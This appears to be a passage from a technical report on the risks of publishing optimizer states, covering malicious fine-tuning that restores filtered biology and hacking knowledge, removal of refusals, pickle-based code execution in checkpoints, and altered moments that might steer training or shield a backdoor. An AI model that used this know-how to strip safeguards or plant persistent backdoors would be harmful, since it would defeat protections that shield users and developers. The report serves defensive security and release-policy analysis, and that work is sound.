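Removing refusals takes little training because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that publishes open-weight models, describes this aim in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) as decoupling dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. An attacker who wants the missing capability has to teach it to the model, which takes more training and might make an optimizer state more useful.

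In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

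The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the leading post-training safeguards.

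These models were small and weren't trained as chatbots, and a better attack might have succeeded. An attacker could also get around the filter without any training, because the filtered models could use an answer from a passage included in the prompt. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

The 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and an optimizer state doesn't supply any. The public collection of biology documents they used, together with related datasets and test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

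### An inherited state over 10,000 steps

A 100-step warm-up would be 1% of such an attack. Skipping it would save at most about ten minutes, or $1 at the same price.

The old moments would also fade early in the run if $\beta_2$ were 0.95. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the developer's gradients would still make up 37% of $v$ after 1,000 steps, so they could affect more of the attack.

A filtered model's optimizer state might matter more than this arithmetic suggests. If some weights would mainly handle the missing subject, they may have received only small gradients in pretraining, which would leave their entries in $v$ small. Adam divides by the square root of $v$, so the attacker's first batches would move those weights unusually far. That could speed up the learning or destabilise it. The effect is probably slight, since most weights contribute to many subjects, but no one appears to have measured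 it. No one seems to have published an attack on a filtered model that starts from the developer's optimizer state, either.

### gpt-oss and a larger budget

OpenAI considered a much richer attacker before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled team that could spend up to several million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

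Refusals fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model beat the company's o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the tuned model had not reached its "High" risk level in either field. Open models have become far more capable since then, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do with a current one.

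Suppose skipping the warm-up saved an attacker 1% of the assumed million-dollar budget, or $10,000. A team that has the experts and software for the attack and can afford the other $990,000 is unlikely to give up because it lacks the last $10,000.

Wallace and colleagues also found that partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. It made no such cut for o4-mini, yet the two models performed about equally well in biology after the researchers trained both to stop refusing. Halving the data therefore removed little knowledge that an attacker would need to restore.

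### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI released a model after removing some hacking-related material from its training. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security-related text in one stage of training and security tasks in another, and removed both for the public release while keeping the general programming tasks.

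Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software. The figures for Kimi K3 and the rival Chinese model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

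The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, and the public model still exploits four out of five flaws. An attacker who wanted slightly more capability could download DeepSeek's model instead of training one. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much fine-tuning it would take to regain the 9.5 points, with or without Moonshot's optimizer state. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much fine-tuning it takes to reteach a skill, but it suggests that a developer has to remove a great deal of the skill before that amount matters.

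### Checkpoints from before safety training

A weights-only checkpoint could help an attacker more than any optimizer state. If a developer publishes a version of the model from before safety training, the attacker has no refusals to remove. Anyone who obtained the weights of Moonshot's 90.5% version would have its stronger hacking skills without doing any training. Wallace and colleagues likewise kept the weights of their tuned gpt-oss models private.

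An earlier checkpoint's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can already do. Kimi K3.1 Pro acquired most of its skill at exploiting flaws after Kimi K3, so an attacker would lose far more by going back to the older model than by accepting the cuts in the new one. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining also tends to follow instructions poorly, so the attacker would have to train it to be useful.

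It isn't certain that a model without post-training is easier to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues compared models with and without post-training in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and the post-trained models were more resistant in one family and less resistant in the other. Many developers also publish the pretrained model alongside the chat model already, and when they do, another checkpoint from the end of pretraining adds nothing.

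Publishing earlier checkpoints is riskier for a developer that relies on several layers of protection. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with a safeguard, added after pretraining, that made the model worse at using dangerous passages in a prompt. A checkpoint from before that step would have only the filter's protection. If the developer had filtered data only in the last stage of pretraining, a checkpoint from before that stage might also contain the unwanted knowledge.

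Optimizer state files often include the 32-bit master weights, so publishing them can accidentally expose an earlier version of the model. Someone who publishes a chat model and, separately, its optimizer state from pretraining may have published the whole model as it was before safety training. An attacker could extract those weights and ignore the moments.

### An experiment that would settle the question

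Anyone who has the files can easily test how much a saved optimizer state helps with malicious fine-tuning. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a good place to start, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in their data. The researchers could train each model from several starting points, with the same new text in the same order.

| Start of the attack | What it would test |
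|---|---|
| Final weights, fresh optimizer state | What an attacker can do with a weights-only release |
| Final weights, saved $m$ and $v$ | Whether the full state helps |
| Final weights, saved $v$ only | Whether any benefit comes from the second moment |
| Final weights, moments built from the new text at a learning rate of zero | Whether the attacker could produce the same benefit without the developer's files |
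| Weights from before safety training, fresh optimizer state | Whether an earlier checkpoint helps more |

The last row needs a model with safety training, which could be a version of the same models with refusals or another safeguard added.

Each starting point should get the same number of steps and tuning attempts. Its learning rate should be tuned separately, because *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* found that the harm from mismatched optimizers grew with the strength of the updates. All runs should use the same schedule shape. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, the runs with fresh moments began a new schedule with a 250-step warm-up, while the runs that kept their moments continued the old one, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the moments with that of the schedule.

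The researchers should record how many steps each run takes to reach a given level of the missing knowledge, provided that the model keeps its general abilities. Measurements after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether an early advantage lasts. To test for small differences, Takahashi and colleagues used 40 pairs of runs for each comparison and set in advance how close two results had to be to count as equivalent. A similar margin would help the researchers distinguish a finding of no benefit from a failure to detect one.

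Testing several optimizers would take more compute, because each needs its own pretrained models. The tests should include AdamW with a $\beta_2$ of both 0.95 and 0.999, and Shampoo, because its original version accumulates its matrices without decay. They should also include Muon, with each model fine-tuned by the optimizer that pretrained it. Otherwise the penalty for switching from AdamW, which Li and colleagues measured in their study of Muon and AdamW, would obscure any effect of the saved state.

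Thirty runs as long as the *Deep Ignorance* attacks would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining one more 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens would take about 16,000, so the comparison of optimizers would have to use smaller models. The filtered subject could be harmless, such as the rules of an obscure sport, because the experiment would measure how fast a model learns what its developer left out. If the saved state halved the steps needed for filtered models, it would seriously weaken filtering as a safeguard, but a 1% saving would make no practical difference to an attacker.

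## Risks to people who load a published training state

Loading a training state from a stranger may run a program hidden in the files, and the optimizer moments may have been altered in ways that steer later training. At least one attacker has hidden code in checkpoints. The danger from altered moments is inferred from experiments on small models.

### Files that can run code

Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some instructions make Python look up a function by name and call it. In an ordinary checkpoint, these functions rebuild arrays of numbers, but an attacker can write a file that calls other functions to steal passwords or install software when someone opens it. The `.pt` and `.pth` files that PyTorch programs usually write contain pickles.

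Safetensors, now the common format for published weights, has no such instructions. Each file is a list of names, shapes and number types, followed by the numbers. NVIDIA's manual notes that the format doesn't allow saving Python code.

Much of the training state has not moved from pickle to safetensors. NVIDIA's library can save weights as safetensors, but it writes the data loader's position, the random-number state and the step scheduler to `.pt` files. It always saves the optimizer state in PyTorch's distributed format, whose index file has traditionally been a pickle. DeepSpeed, the library that EleutherAI and BigScience used for their large models, puts optimizer states in files ending in `_optim_states.pt`. Publishing only safetensors weights avoids the risk that a pickle file will run malicious code when a user loads it, but adding the rest of the checkpoint usually brings that risk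 back.

Even users who want only the weights may have to open optimizer-state files. PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, has a tool that turns a DeepSpeed checkpoint into an ordinary weights file. According to *Unsafe Deserialization in DeepSpeed utility function when loading the model file* (2025), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, the tool needs an optimizer-state file to find the weights.

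### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a restricted mode called `weights_only`, which despite its name also loads optimizer states made of plain tensors. In this mode, PyTorch doesn't import anything named in the file and calls only functions on an approved list. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that the mode would become the default in version 2.6, which came out in January 2025.

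One reason the announcement gives is an attack by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who sabotaged training on a large cluster, partly by inserting malicious code into model checkpoints. Files from colleagues can therefore be dangerous too.

The new default doesn't protect every user. Restricted mode rejects NumPy arrays and many other objects unless the user approves them, and a user who gets an error may turn the restriction off. A program can also override the default by choosing the mode itself. DeepSpeed's developers responded to PyTorch's warning by setting the mode in their code, in a change titled *Add explicit parameters for torch.load*. DeepSpeed users therefore need to check which mode their version selects.

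Restricted mode has had serious flaws. In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even when the mode was on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions before 2.10.0, that lets a file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code.

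Fixes can take a long time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages in two releases of that operating system as vulnerable to the later flaw.

### Flaws in training libraries

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 concern the libraries that load whole checkpoints. The CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025) found that PyTorch Lightning loaded optimizer states and distributed checkpoints without checking them or requiring restricted mode. The center had notified the library's developer almost a year earlier but had received no statement.

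Two later reports concern Lightning's ordinary function for loading a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) says the function didn't use restricted mode, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58659* says a malicious checkpoint could bypass restricted mode.

When a user resumes a fine-tuning run, the Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library reloads the saved random-number state from a file that few users would suspect. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) reports that a malicious version of this file could run code on older versions of PyTorch. Tenable's *CVE-2026-1839* lists the version that fixes the weakness.

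Hugging Face chose not to fix a checkpoint-loading flaw in Accelerate, its library for training on several processors. The company closed the report in October 2025 and said it would make no changes, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Accelerate Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). In *CVE-2025-14925*, which covers the same flaw, Red Hat advises users to avoid untrusted checkpoint files.

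| Library | What it loads unsafely | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning | Optimizer states and distributed checkpoints | 2.4.0 and earlier | None listed in the 2025 notice |
| PyTorch Lightning | Model checkpoints, without restricted mode | 2.6.0 and earlier | Turn on restricted mode, but see the next row |
| PyTorch Lightning | Model checkpoints, despite restricted mode | Up to 2.6.5 | Code change d710d68 |
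| Transformers | Random-number state | Those supporting PyTorch 2.2 or later, if run with PyTorch below 2.6 | 5.0.0rc3 |
| Accelerate | Checkpoints | Not specified | None planned |

In all these cases, the attacker has to get someone to open a malicious file. People who only run a model have no reason to open its optimizer state, so the risk is mainly to those who resume training or convert checkpoints.

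### Moving the first moment between models

Even if a training state contains only numbers, changes to Adam's moments, $m$ and $v$, can affect the person who loads it. The model's outputs depend on its weights, so they stay the same until training resumes and Adam uses the altered moments to compute an update. No test of the model before then can detect the change.

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, measured this effect while studying how models pick up traits from data that never mentions them. Xu trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on number sequences. A model with a preference for owls wrote the sequences for one copy, and an ordinary model wrote them for the other. The copies shared their first 40 updates, then each received four updates on its own data.

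Xu next transplanted every combination of the weights, $m$, and $v$ from the owl copy into the neutral copy, then gave each resulting model the same four further updates without the owl data. When Xu transplanted only $m$, the model's weights and internal activity were at first identical to those of the neutral copy but diverged as training continued.

The first moment, $m$, accounted for only part of the influence. Transplanting the weights and $m$ together reproduced nearly all of the difference between the copies, with a squared error about 0.5% of that from predicting no difference. Transplanting only the weights or only $m$ did not achieve this, and transplanting only $v$ was no better than transplanting nothing. Xu found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B.

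The direction of the final effect depended on the later training. In another experiment, Xu started from the full difference between the two copies, including their weights, and tried three specially designed continuations of eight updates each. The owl data's average effects on the model's preference for owls were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. With 42 ordinary continuations in random order, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13.

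This unpredictability would make an attack hard to aim. Xu correctly predicted the direction in all 42 cases, but only by using the later training batches and following all eight updates. Calculations that stopped after four or fewer updates did worse than simple baselines. An attacker rarely knows what data a stranger will train on, although many people do fine-tune on the same few public datasets. The unpredictability also makes testing harder for defenders, because a trial run on one dataset could look harmless when a run on another would not.

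Xu transplanted moments produced by ordinary training, not by an attacker, who could choose much larger values. Xu's review of related work covers backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) and poisoned gradients, both designed to survive later training, but no deliberately altered optimizer states. Takahashi and colleagues also swapped only moments from ordinary training. Neither paper shows that anyone can poison an optimizer state to produce a chosen behaviour.

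### How long an altered state could matter

Any alteration to the moments fades at the same rate as old gradients. The table shows roughly how many steps the altered part takes to fall to 1% of the moment's normal size.

| Initial size of the alteration | m, β₁ = 0.9 | v, β₂ = 0.95 | v, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the normal value | 44 | 90 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 times the normal value | 110 | 225 | 11,500 |
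| 1,000,000 times the normal value | 175 | 360 | 18,400 |

After eight steps at Adam's default decay rates, 43% of a change to $m$ remains, compared with 99% of a change to $v$. Short experiments therefore mostly capture the effects of $m$. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) makes this point about its own eight-step window.

While it lasts, an alteration $\Delta$ to a weight's $m$ pushes the weight the same way at every step. If $v$ stays about the same, the pushes add up to

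$$\alpha\,\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt v}\sum_{k\ge 1}\beta_1^k = \alpha\,\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt v}\cdot\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, altering a weight's saved first moment by $\sqrt v$ moves the weight by a total of nine times the learning rate. A 100-step warm-up would reduce this to about 0.9 times the peak learning rate, because most of the alteration fades while the rate is still low. Gradient clipping wouldn't help, since it limits new gradients and doesn't change the saved moments.

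Altering $v$ could have a longer effect. If an attacker made a weight's $v$ a million times too large, Adam's steps for that weight would be a thousand times too small. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the weight would barely move during an ordinary fine-tune. An attacker might do this to keep fine-tuning from removing a backdoor already in the weights, though this is speculation.

The weights can keep a trace of the tampering after the moments have recovered. Xu proves that applying the same AdamW updates to two different training states can't make them identical, because each update can be reversed exactly. The proof doesn't account for rounding, and the remaining difference could be arbitrarily small, so the result doesn't show that any change in behaviour would last.

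Whether a change in behaviour lasts depends on the later training data. If the altered moments made the model worse at predicting the user's text, new gradients would counteract the change. But if the change affected behaviour only when a secret phrase appeared, and that phrase never occurred in the data, the gradients would not correct it. AdamW's weight decay would do little to remove it, because at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it shrinks the weights by only 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

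For an attacker who controls a whole repository, putting a backdoor directly into the weights would be simpler than altering the optimizer's moments. Altered moments would be more useful against someone who has compared the weights with a trusted copy but takes the optimizer state from elsewhere.

### What recipients can do

Publishers can remove the risk of code execution by storing $m$ and $v$ as safetensors and the few remaining settings as plain text. If they don't, the recipient must open the original files at least once to convert them. The safest way to do this is in restricted mode in an up-to-date version of PyTorch, on an isolated machine with no passwords or private data. The CERT Coordination Center also recommends isolation, as well as requiring valid signatures and analyzing each file before use.

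A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the values in it are trustworthy. If an insider like the ByteDance intern tampered with a checkpoint before the company signed it, the signature would still be valid.

Recipients can also check the numbers. No entry of $v$ should be negative, and no entry of $m$ should be too large for its $v$, because both averages come from the same gradients. Provided that $\beta_1^2$ is less than $\beta_2$, Adam's update rule implies that

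$$\frac{m^2}{v} \le \frac{(1-\beta_1)^2}{(1-\beta_2)\left(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2\right)}$$

With a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, $m$ can be at most about 1.2 times $\sqrt v$ if $\beta_2$ is 0.95, and about 7.3 times if it is 0.999. Xu notes the extreme case, in which a $v$ of zero means that $m$ must be zero too. (Rounding can break this rule for extremely small gradients.)

These limits would catch crude tampering, but a careful attacker could stay within them. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the largest permitted $m$ could still move a weight by about 65 times the learning rate. The limits also wouldn't catch an inflated $v$. To detect one, the recipient could compute gradients on suitable text and check whether their squares are similar in size to $v$.

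A recipient can run a stronger check when the developer has published the training data and its order, as AI2 did for OLMo. The weights hardly change over the last 90 or so batches of a run, so the recipient could compute the gradients for those batches at the published weights and use them to closely approximate both moments.

The settings saved with the moments also need checking. Loading a PyTorch optimizer state normally replaces the user's learning rate and decay rates with the saved ones. An attacker could raise $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ to make an alteration to the moments last far longer than the table indicates.

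Starting with a fresh optimizer state avoids the risk of altered moments and settings. Discarding the saved state does little harm in continued pretraining, where tests found no lasting benefit from keeping it, and probably little in fine-tuning. Researchers who need to resume a run exactly still have to load it. Anyone starting fresh should leave the optimizer file unopened, because hidden code could run while the file loads, before the moments can be cleared. A fresh state also doesn't repair weights that someone has tampered with.

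## Whether laboratories should restrict access to optimizer states

Most developers already leave optimizer states out of their releases, but mainly because the files are large and few people want them. A deliberate restriction would go further. The laboratory would treat the state as a controlled artifact, which only approved people can open, with logs of who opened it and protection against theft. To justify doing this for every model, someone would have to show four things:

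1. The optimizer state holds information that the weights lack.
2. Someone can extract that information, or use the state to save a significant cost.
3. The resulting harm outweighs the loss to research.
4. Restricting the files is practical.

These claims are all true for some models but not for others, depending mostly on whether the training data was private and how much of it there was.

### Testing the argument

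Xu's experiments are good evidence that the optimizer state holds information that the weights don't, since models with the same weights but different first moments diverged once training resumed. However, OLMo's optimizer states reveal almost nothing new, because outsiders can recompute the moments from the data that AI2 published.

The best evidence that attackers could extract training text from optimizer states is mathematical, because the first moment is the kind of gradient sum from which *DAGER* recovers small batches of text. Nobody has published an attack on a saved optimizer state, but this offers limited reassurance because hardly any public states come from private data, which leaves little to attack. Attacks on gradients have also improved quickly, and a developer can publish a withheld file later but can't recall it once people have copies. For a small fine-tune on private data,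 a developer should therefore assume that extraction works until someone has tested it. The same caution is harder to justify for pretraining, where the batches are far too large for any published attack.

The alternative claim, that having the optimizer state saves a significant amount of training, has little support. Two studies of continued pretraining found no lasting benefit from keeping the state, and in fine-tuning it would save a short warm-up at most. The claim has not been tested for Shampoo's matrices or for attacks on filtered models.

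Whether the harm outweighs the loss to research also depends on the data. Suppose a hospital publishes the optimizer state of a model it fine-tuned on 10,000 patients' records, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone recovers identifiable text about 100 of them. The expected number of patients exposed is only 0.1, but that still outweighs the benefit to most recipients, who save a few minutes of computing. For a model trained on public text, the benefit outweighs the harm, because anyone can already read the text and researchers who want to branch from the middle of a run need the original state.

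Laboratories can easily withhold optimizer states from a release, since the ordinary export already omits them. Restricting access inside a laboratory is harder because processors fail often and every restart needs the latest state. If a manager had to approve each restart, expensive processors would sit idle, so the restart program needs permanent access. An intruder who takes over that program gets the same access. Restriction is also pointless if a recipient can produce an equivalent file, for example by estimating $v$ from public text similar to the developer's training text.

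### What US rules count as a model weight

Several governments have written rules about protecting model weights, and whether those rules cover Adam's moments depends on how they define a weight. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as a numerical parameter within a model that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". The moments don't meet this definition, because they don't affect a model's outputs until someone resumes training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

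The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, used a broader definition. It required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, and it defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Training computes $m$ and $v$ from the data, so one could argue that they qualify. But the rule's examples were weights and biases, and it added that parameters "are also known as model weights", which suggests that its drafters were thinking only of the model itself. The question never came up in practice, because in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

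California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is in force. According to the copy in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine "how inputs are transformed into outputs". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, set nearly identical conditions. Training adjusts the optimizer's moments at every step, but they don't help turn inputs into outputs, so they don't meet SB 53's definition of a weight.

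| Rule | Test for a weight | 32-bit master weights | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Helps determine the model's outputs | Yes | No |
| 2025 export rule (abandoned) | Any value learned during training | Yes | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | Adjusted through training and helps turn inputs into outputs | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Adjusted through training and helps turn inputs into outputs | Yes | No |

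The master weights matter most in practice because a full training state normally contains them. Anyone who steals that state has therefore stolen model weights under all four definitions, even if the training run was unfinished. NTIA, the US agency that studied open-weight models for the Biden administration, listed weights from intermediate checkpoints as a type of model weight. The legal gap therefore concerns files that hold only the moments, such as a compressed $v$.

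The gap has consequences for theft and tampering. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer. It also makes them report the theft of a frontier model's weights, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped that condition. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says an earlier federal draft from June 2026 did too. With or without the condition, a thief who took only the moments would not have taken weights. An insider who altered the moments would not have modified any weights either, at least until training resumed and Adam applied the altered values.

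Rules that cover computer systems as well as weights leave a smaller gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state and international rules and found that nearly all of them require developers to protect model weights and systems against unauthorized access. A duty to secure a storage system protects every file on it, including optimizer states. The abandoned export rule would similarly have required approved foreign data centres to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high security rating as weights, and those techniques could well include a confidential learning-rate schedule.

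An unfinished run can also fall outside these definitions because it hasn't yet used enough computing power. Suppose a company plans to use $2.4\times10^{26}$ operations and an intruder steals the training state a third of the way through. The model has then had only $0.8\times10^{26}$ operations of training, which is below the threshold of $10^{26}$ in the export rule, SB 53 and the July bill. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. But it defines a frontier model by the computing power already used, so the stolen weights might not legally be a frontier model's weights.

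None of these texts would stop a developer from deliberately publishing its optimizer states. The export rule exempted published parameters, and its security conditions for data centres explicitly exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model but doesn't forbid the release. The July bill would also have required a new disclosure after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights. Publishing the moments later would count as one only if it changed the model's deployment enough to require another assessment of catastrophic risk, which seems unlikely given how little the moments help an attacker.

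Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under consideration in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval or inspection could extend to training states even if the final definition of a weight doesn't include the optimizer's moments.

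### European rules on security and personal data

The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect their most capable models, and the infrastructure that holds them, against theft. The commitment lasts until the company publishes a model's parameters or securely deletes them. Once the parameters are public, the company could leave the optimizer state poorly protected without breaking this commitment. Ending the commitment at publication makes sense for preventing misuse of the model, since a thief could download it anyway, but it leaves people whose private records were in the training data unprotected.

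The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out in its Opinion 28/2024 when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous under data-protection law. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including other information available to them.

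Applying this test to an optimizer state is an inference, but a fairly direct one. Moments don't change the model's answers, so they don't affect what a person can learn through queries, but they could make direct extraction easier. A developer who tested only the weights would then have left out material available to an attacker. The same would be true if the optimizer state were released later. If a hospital released a model's weights in January after finding them anonymous, and added the optimizer state in June, the January assessment would no longer cover everything a recipient could use.

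The test also requires more than ruling out reconstruction, because membership in a hospital's dataset is itself personal data. In a small fine-tune, a dot product with $m$ might reveal whether a record was in the last few dozen batches. If a regulator found the likelihood of this more than insignificant, the hospital would need a legal basis for publishing the file, and the law sets stricter conditions for health data.

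### Theft from an unreleased run

Someone who steals the full training state of an unfinished run gets a usable model, the benefit of the training already done, and the ability to resume the run. Most of this comes from the weights. In the example above, the stolen weights took $0.8\times10^{26}$ operations to train. A thief with 10,000 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need about 230 days to repeat that work.

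The remaining training would take another $1.6\times10^{26}$ operations. If the moments let the thief skip a warm-up equal to 0.5% of that training, the top of the usual range, they would save a little over two days. The tests of continued pretraining suggest that the actual saving would be smaller. The thief would still need the computing power, software and a good dataset to finish the run. The schedule, settings and recorded losses could also help a rival, but they are useful without the moments.

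A full optimizer state is harder to steal than the weights alone because it takes longer to copy. The 2025 export rule would have made approved data centres limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, with extra restrictions on any connection fast enough to extract them within six months. For a trillion-parameter model with 2 TB of 16-bit weights, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second. At that speed, the two moments would take two years to copy and the full 14 TB state three and a half. A thief under such a limit would take the 16-bit weights and leave the rest. But the 12.6 MB version of $v$ that Mahdavinia and colleagues made for an 8-billion-parameter model would take less than two minutes to copy.

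Published security advice concentrates on the weights. RAND, a research institute, proposed five levels of protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. In their 2025 safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also describe their security goals mainly as preventing the theft of weights. This priority is sensible because almost everything a thief gains comes from the weights.

DeepSpeed stores 32-bit master weights in the files it labels as optimizer states. An engineer who restricted access to the "model" folder but left the "optimizer" folder on ordinary storage would therefore leave the most precise copy of the model exposed. Engineers should classify files by their contents and give the whole training state the same protection as the weights.

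### Options for release

A developer has several choices between publishing everything and publishing only the weights.

| Option | Can recipients resume the original run? | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full state | Yes | Everything the moments and settings reveal |
| Remove the optimizer state | No | Whatever the weights reveal |
| Publish after a delay | Yes, eventually | The same as full publication, but later |
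| Share with vetted researchers | Yes, under supervision | Leaks by people with access |
| Train with differential privacy | Approximately | Limited by the privacy guarantee |
| Clear the moments and refill them with public text | No | Whatever the weights reveal |

Most recipients lose very little if the developer removes the optimizer state. The developer can still list the optimizer, its decay rates and the learning-rate schedule in the model card, which gives people the settings they need to continue training sensibly. Alternatively, the developer can publish the moments and withhold only the configuration, logs and data-loader files.

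Delaying the release of optimizer states protects secrets that matter only for a short time, such as the planned length of a training run, which helps a rival during the run but is nearly useless once the model is out. A delay gives no lasting protection to patients whose medical records are in the training data, because those records stay sensitive for decades and attacks on gradients will probably keep improving. It does give researchers time to test such attacks before a developer makes an irreversible decision.

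Vetted access suits questions that researchers can answer only with the original state. They could send their code to the laboratory, which would run it on the files and return the results. The laboratory would have to check that the results don't include a compressed copy of $v$. SB 53 doesn't treat sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so it would not be an obstacle. Auditors could also use the step counter and batch size to check a developer's figure for training compute. For a simple network, the export rule counted operations as six times the number of parameters times the amount of data, the same approximation that researchers use.

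Differential privacy is the only method proven to limit what the moments can reveal, but the developer has to choose it before training starts. The limit can also be too weak to give much protection, as with the fine-tuned Gemma 2 models.

### Overwriting the moments

A developer could also try to remove private data from the moments by running Adam on public text with the learning rate set to zero. The weights would stay the same while new gradients gradually replaced the old ones in the moments. No published work seems to propose this as a privacy measure, so the idea is an inference from Adam's update rule.

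After $k$ such steps, the first moment is

$$m_k = \beta_1^k\,m_0 + (1-\beta_1)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\beta_1^j\,g_{k-j}$$

where $m_0$ is the private moment and each $g$ is a gradient from public text. The second moment follows the same pattern with $\beta_2$ and squared gradients. The old values shrink as follows:

| Moment | Steps until 1% of the old value remains | Steps until the remainder is below 32-bit rounding |
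|---|---|---|
| m, β₁ = 0.9 | 44 | about 160 |
| v, β₂ = 0.95 | 90 | about 325 |
| v, β₂ = 0.999 | 4,600 | about 16,600 |

Each step takes nearly as much computation as a normal training step. For a run the length of BLOOM's, 90 extra steps would add about 0.1% to the total computation, and 4,600 would add almost 5%.

Reducing $m_0$ to 1% of its original value isn't enough. The weights don't change during the process, so an attacker who knows which public text the developer used can compute the same gradients, subtract their contribution and divide the remainder by $\beta_1^k$ to recover $m_0$. The division would magnify rounding errors a hundredfold, but that would still leave about five of the roughly seven significant digits in a 32-bit number. Different hardware gives slightly different gradients, which would make the result less accurate, but a hospital shouldn't rely on that for protection.

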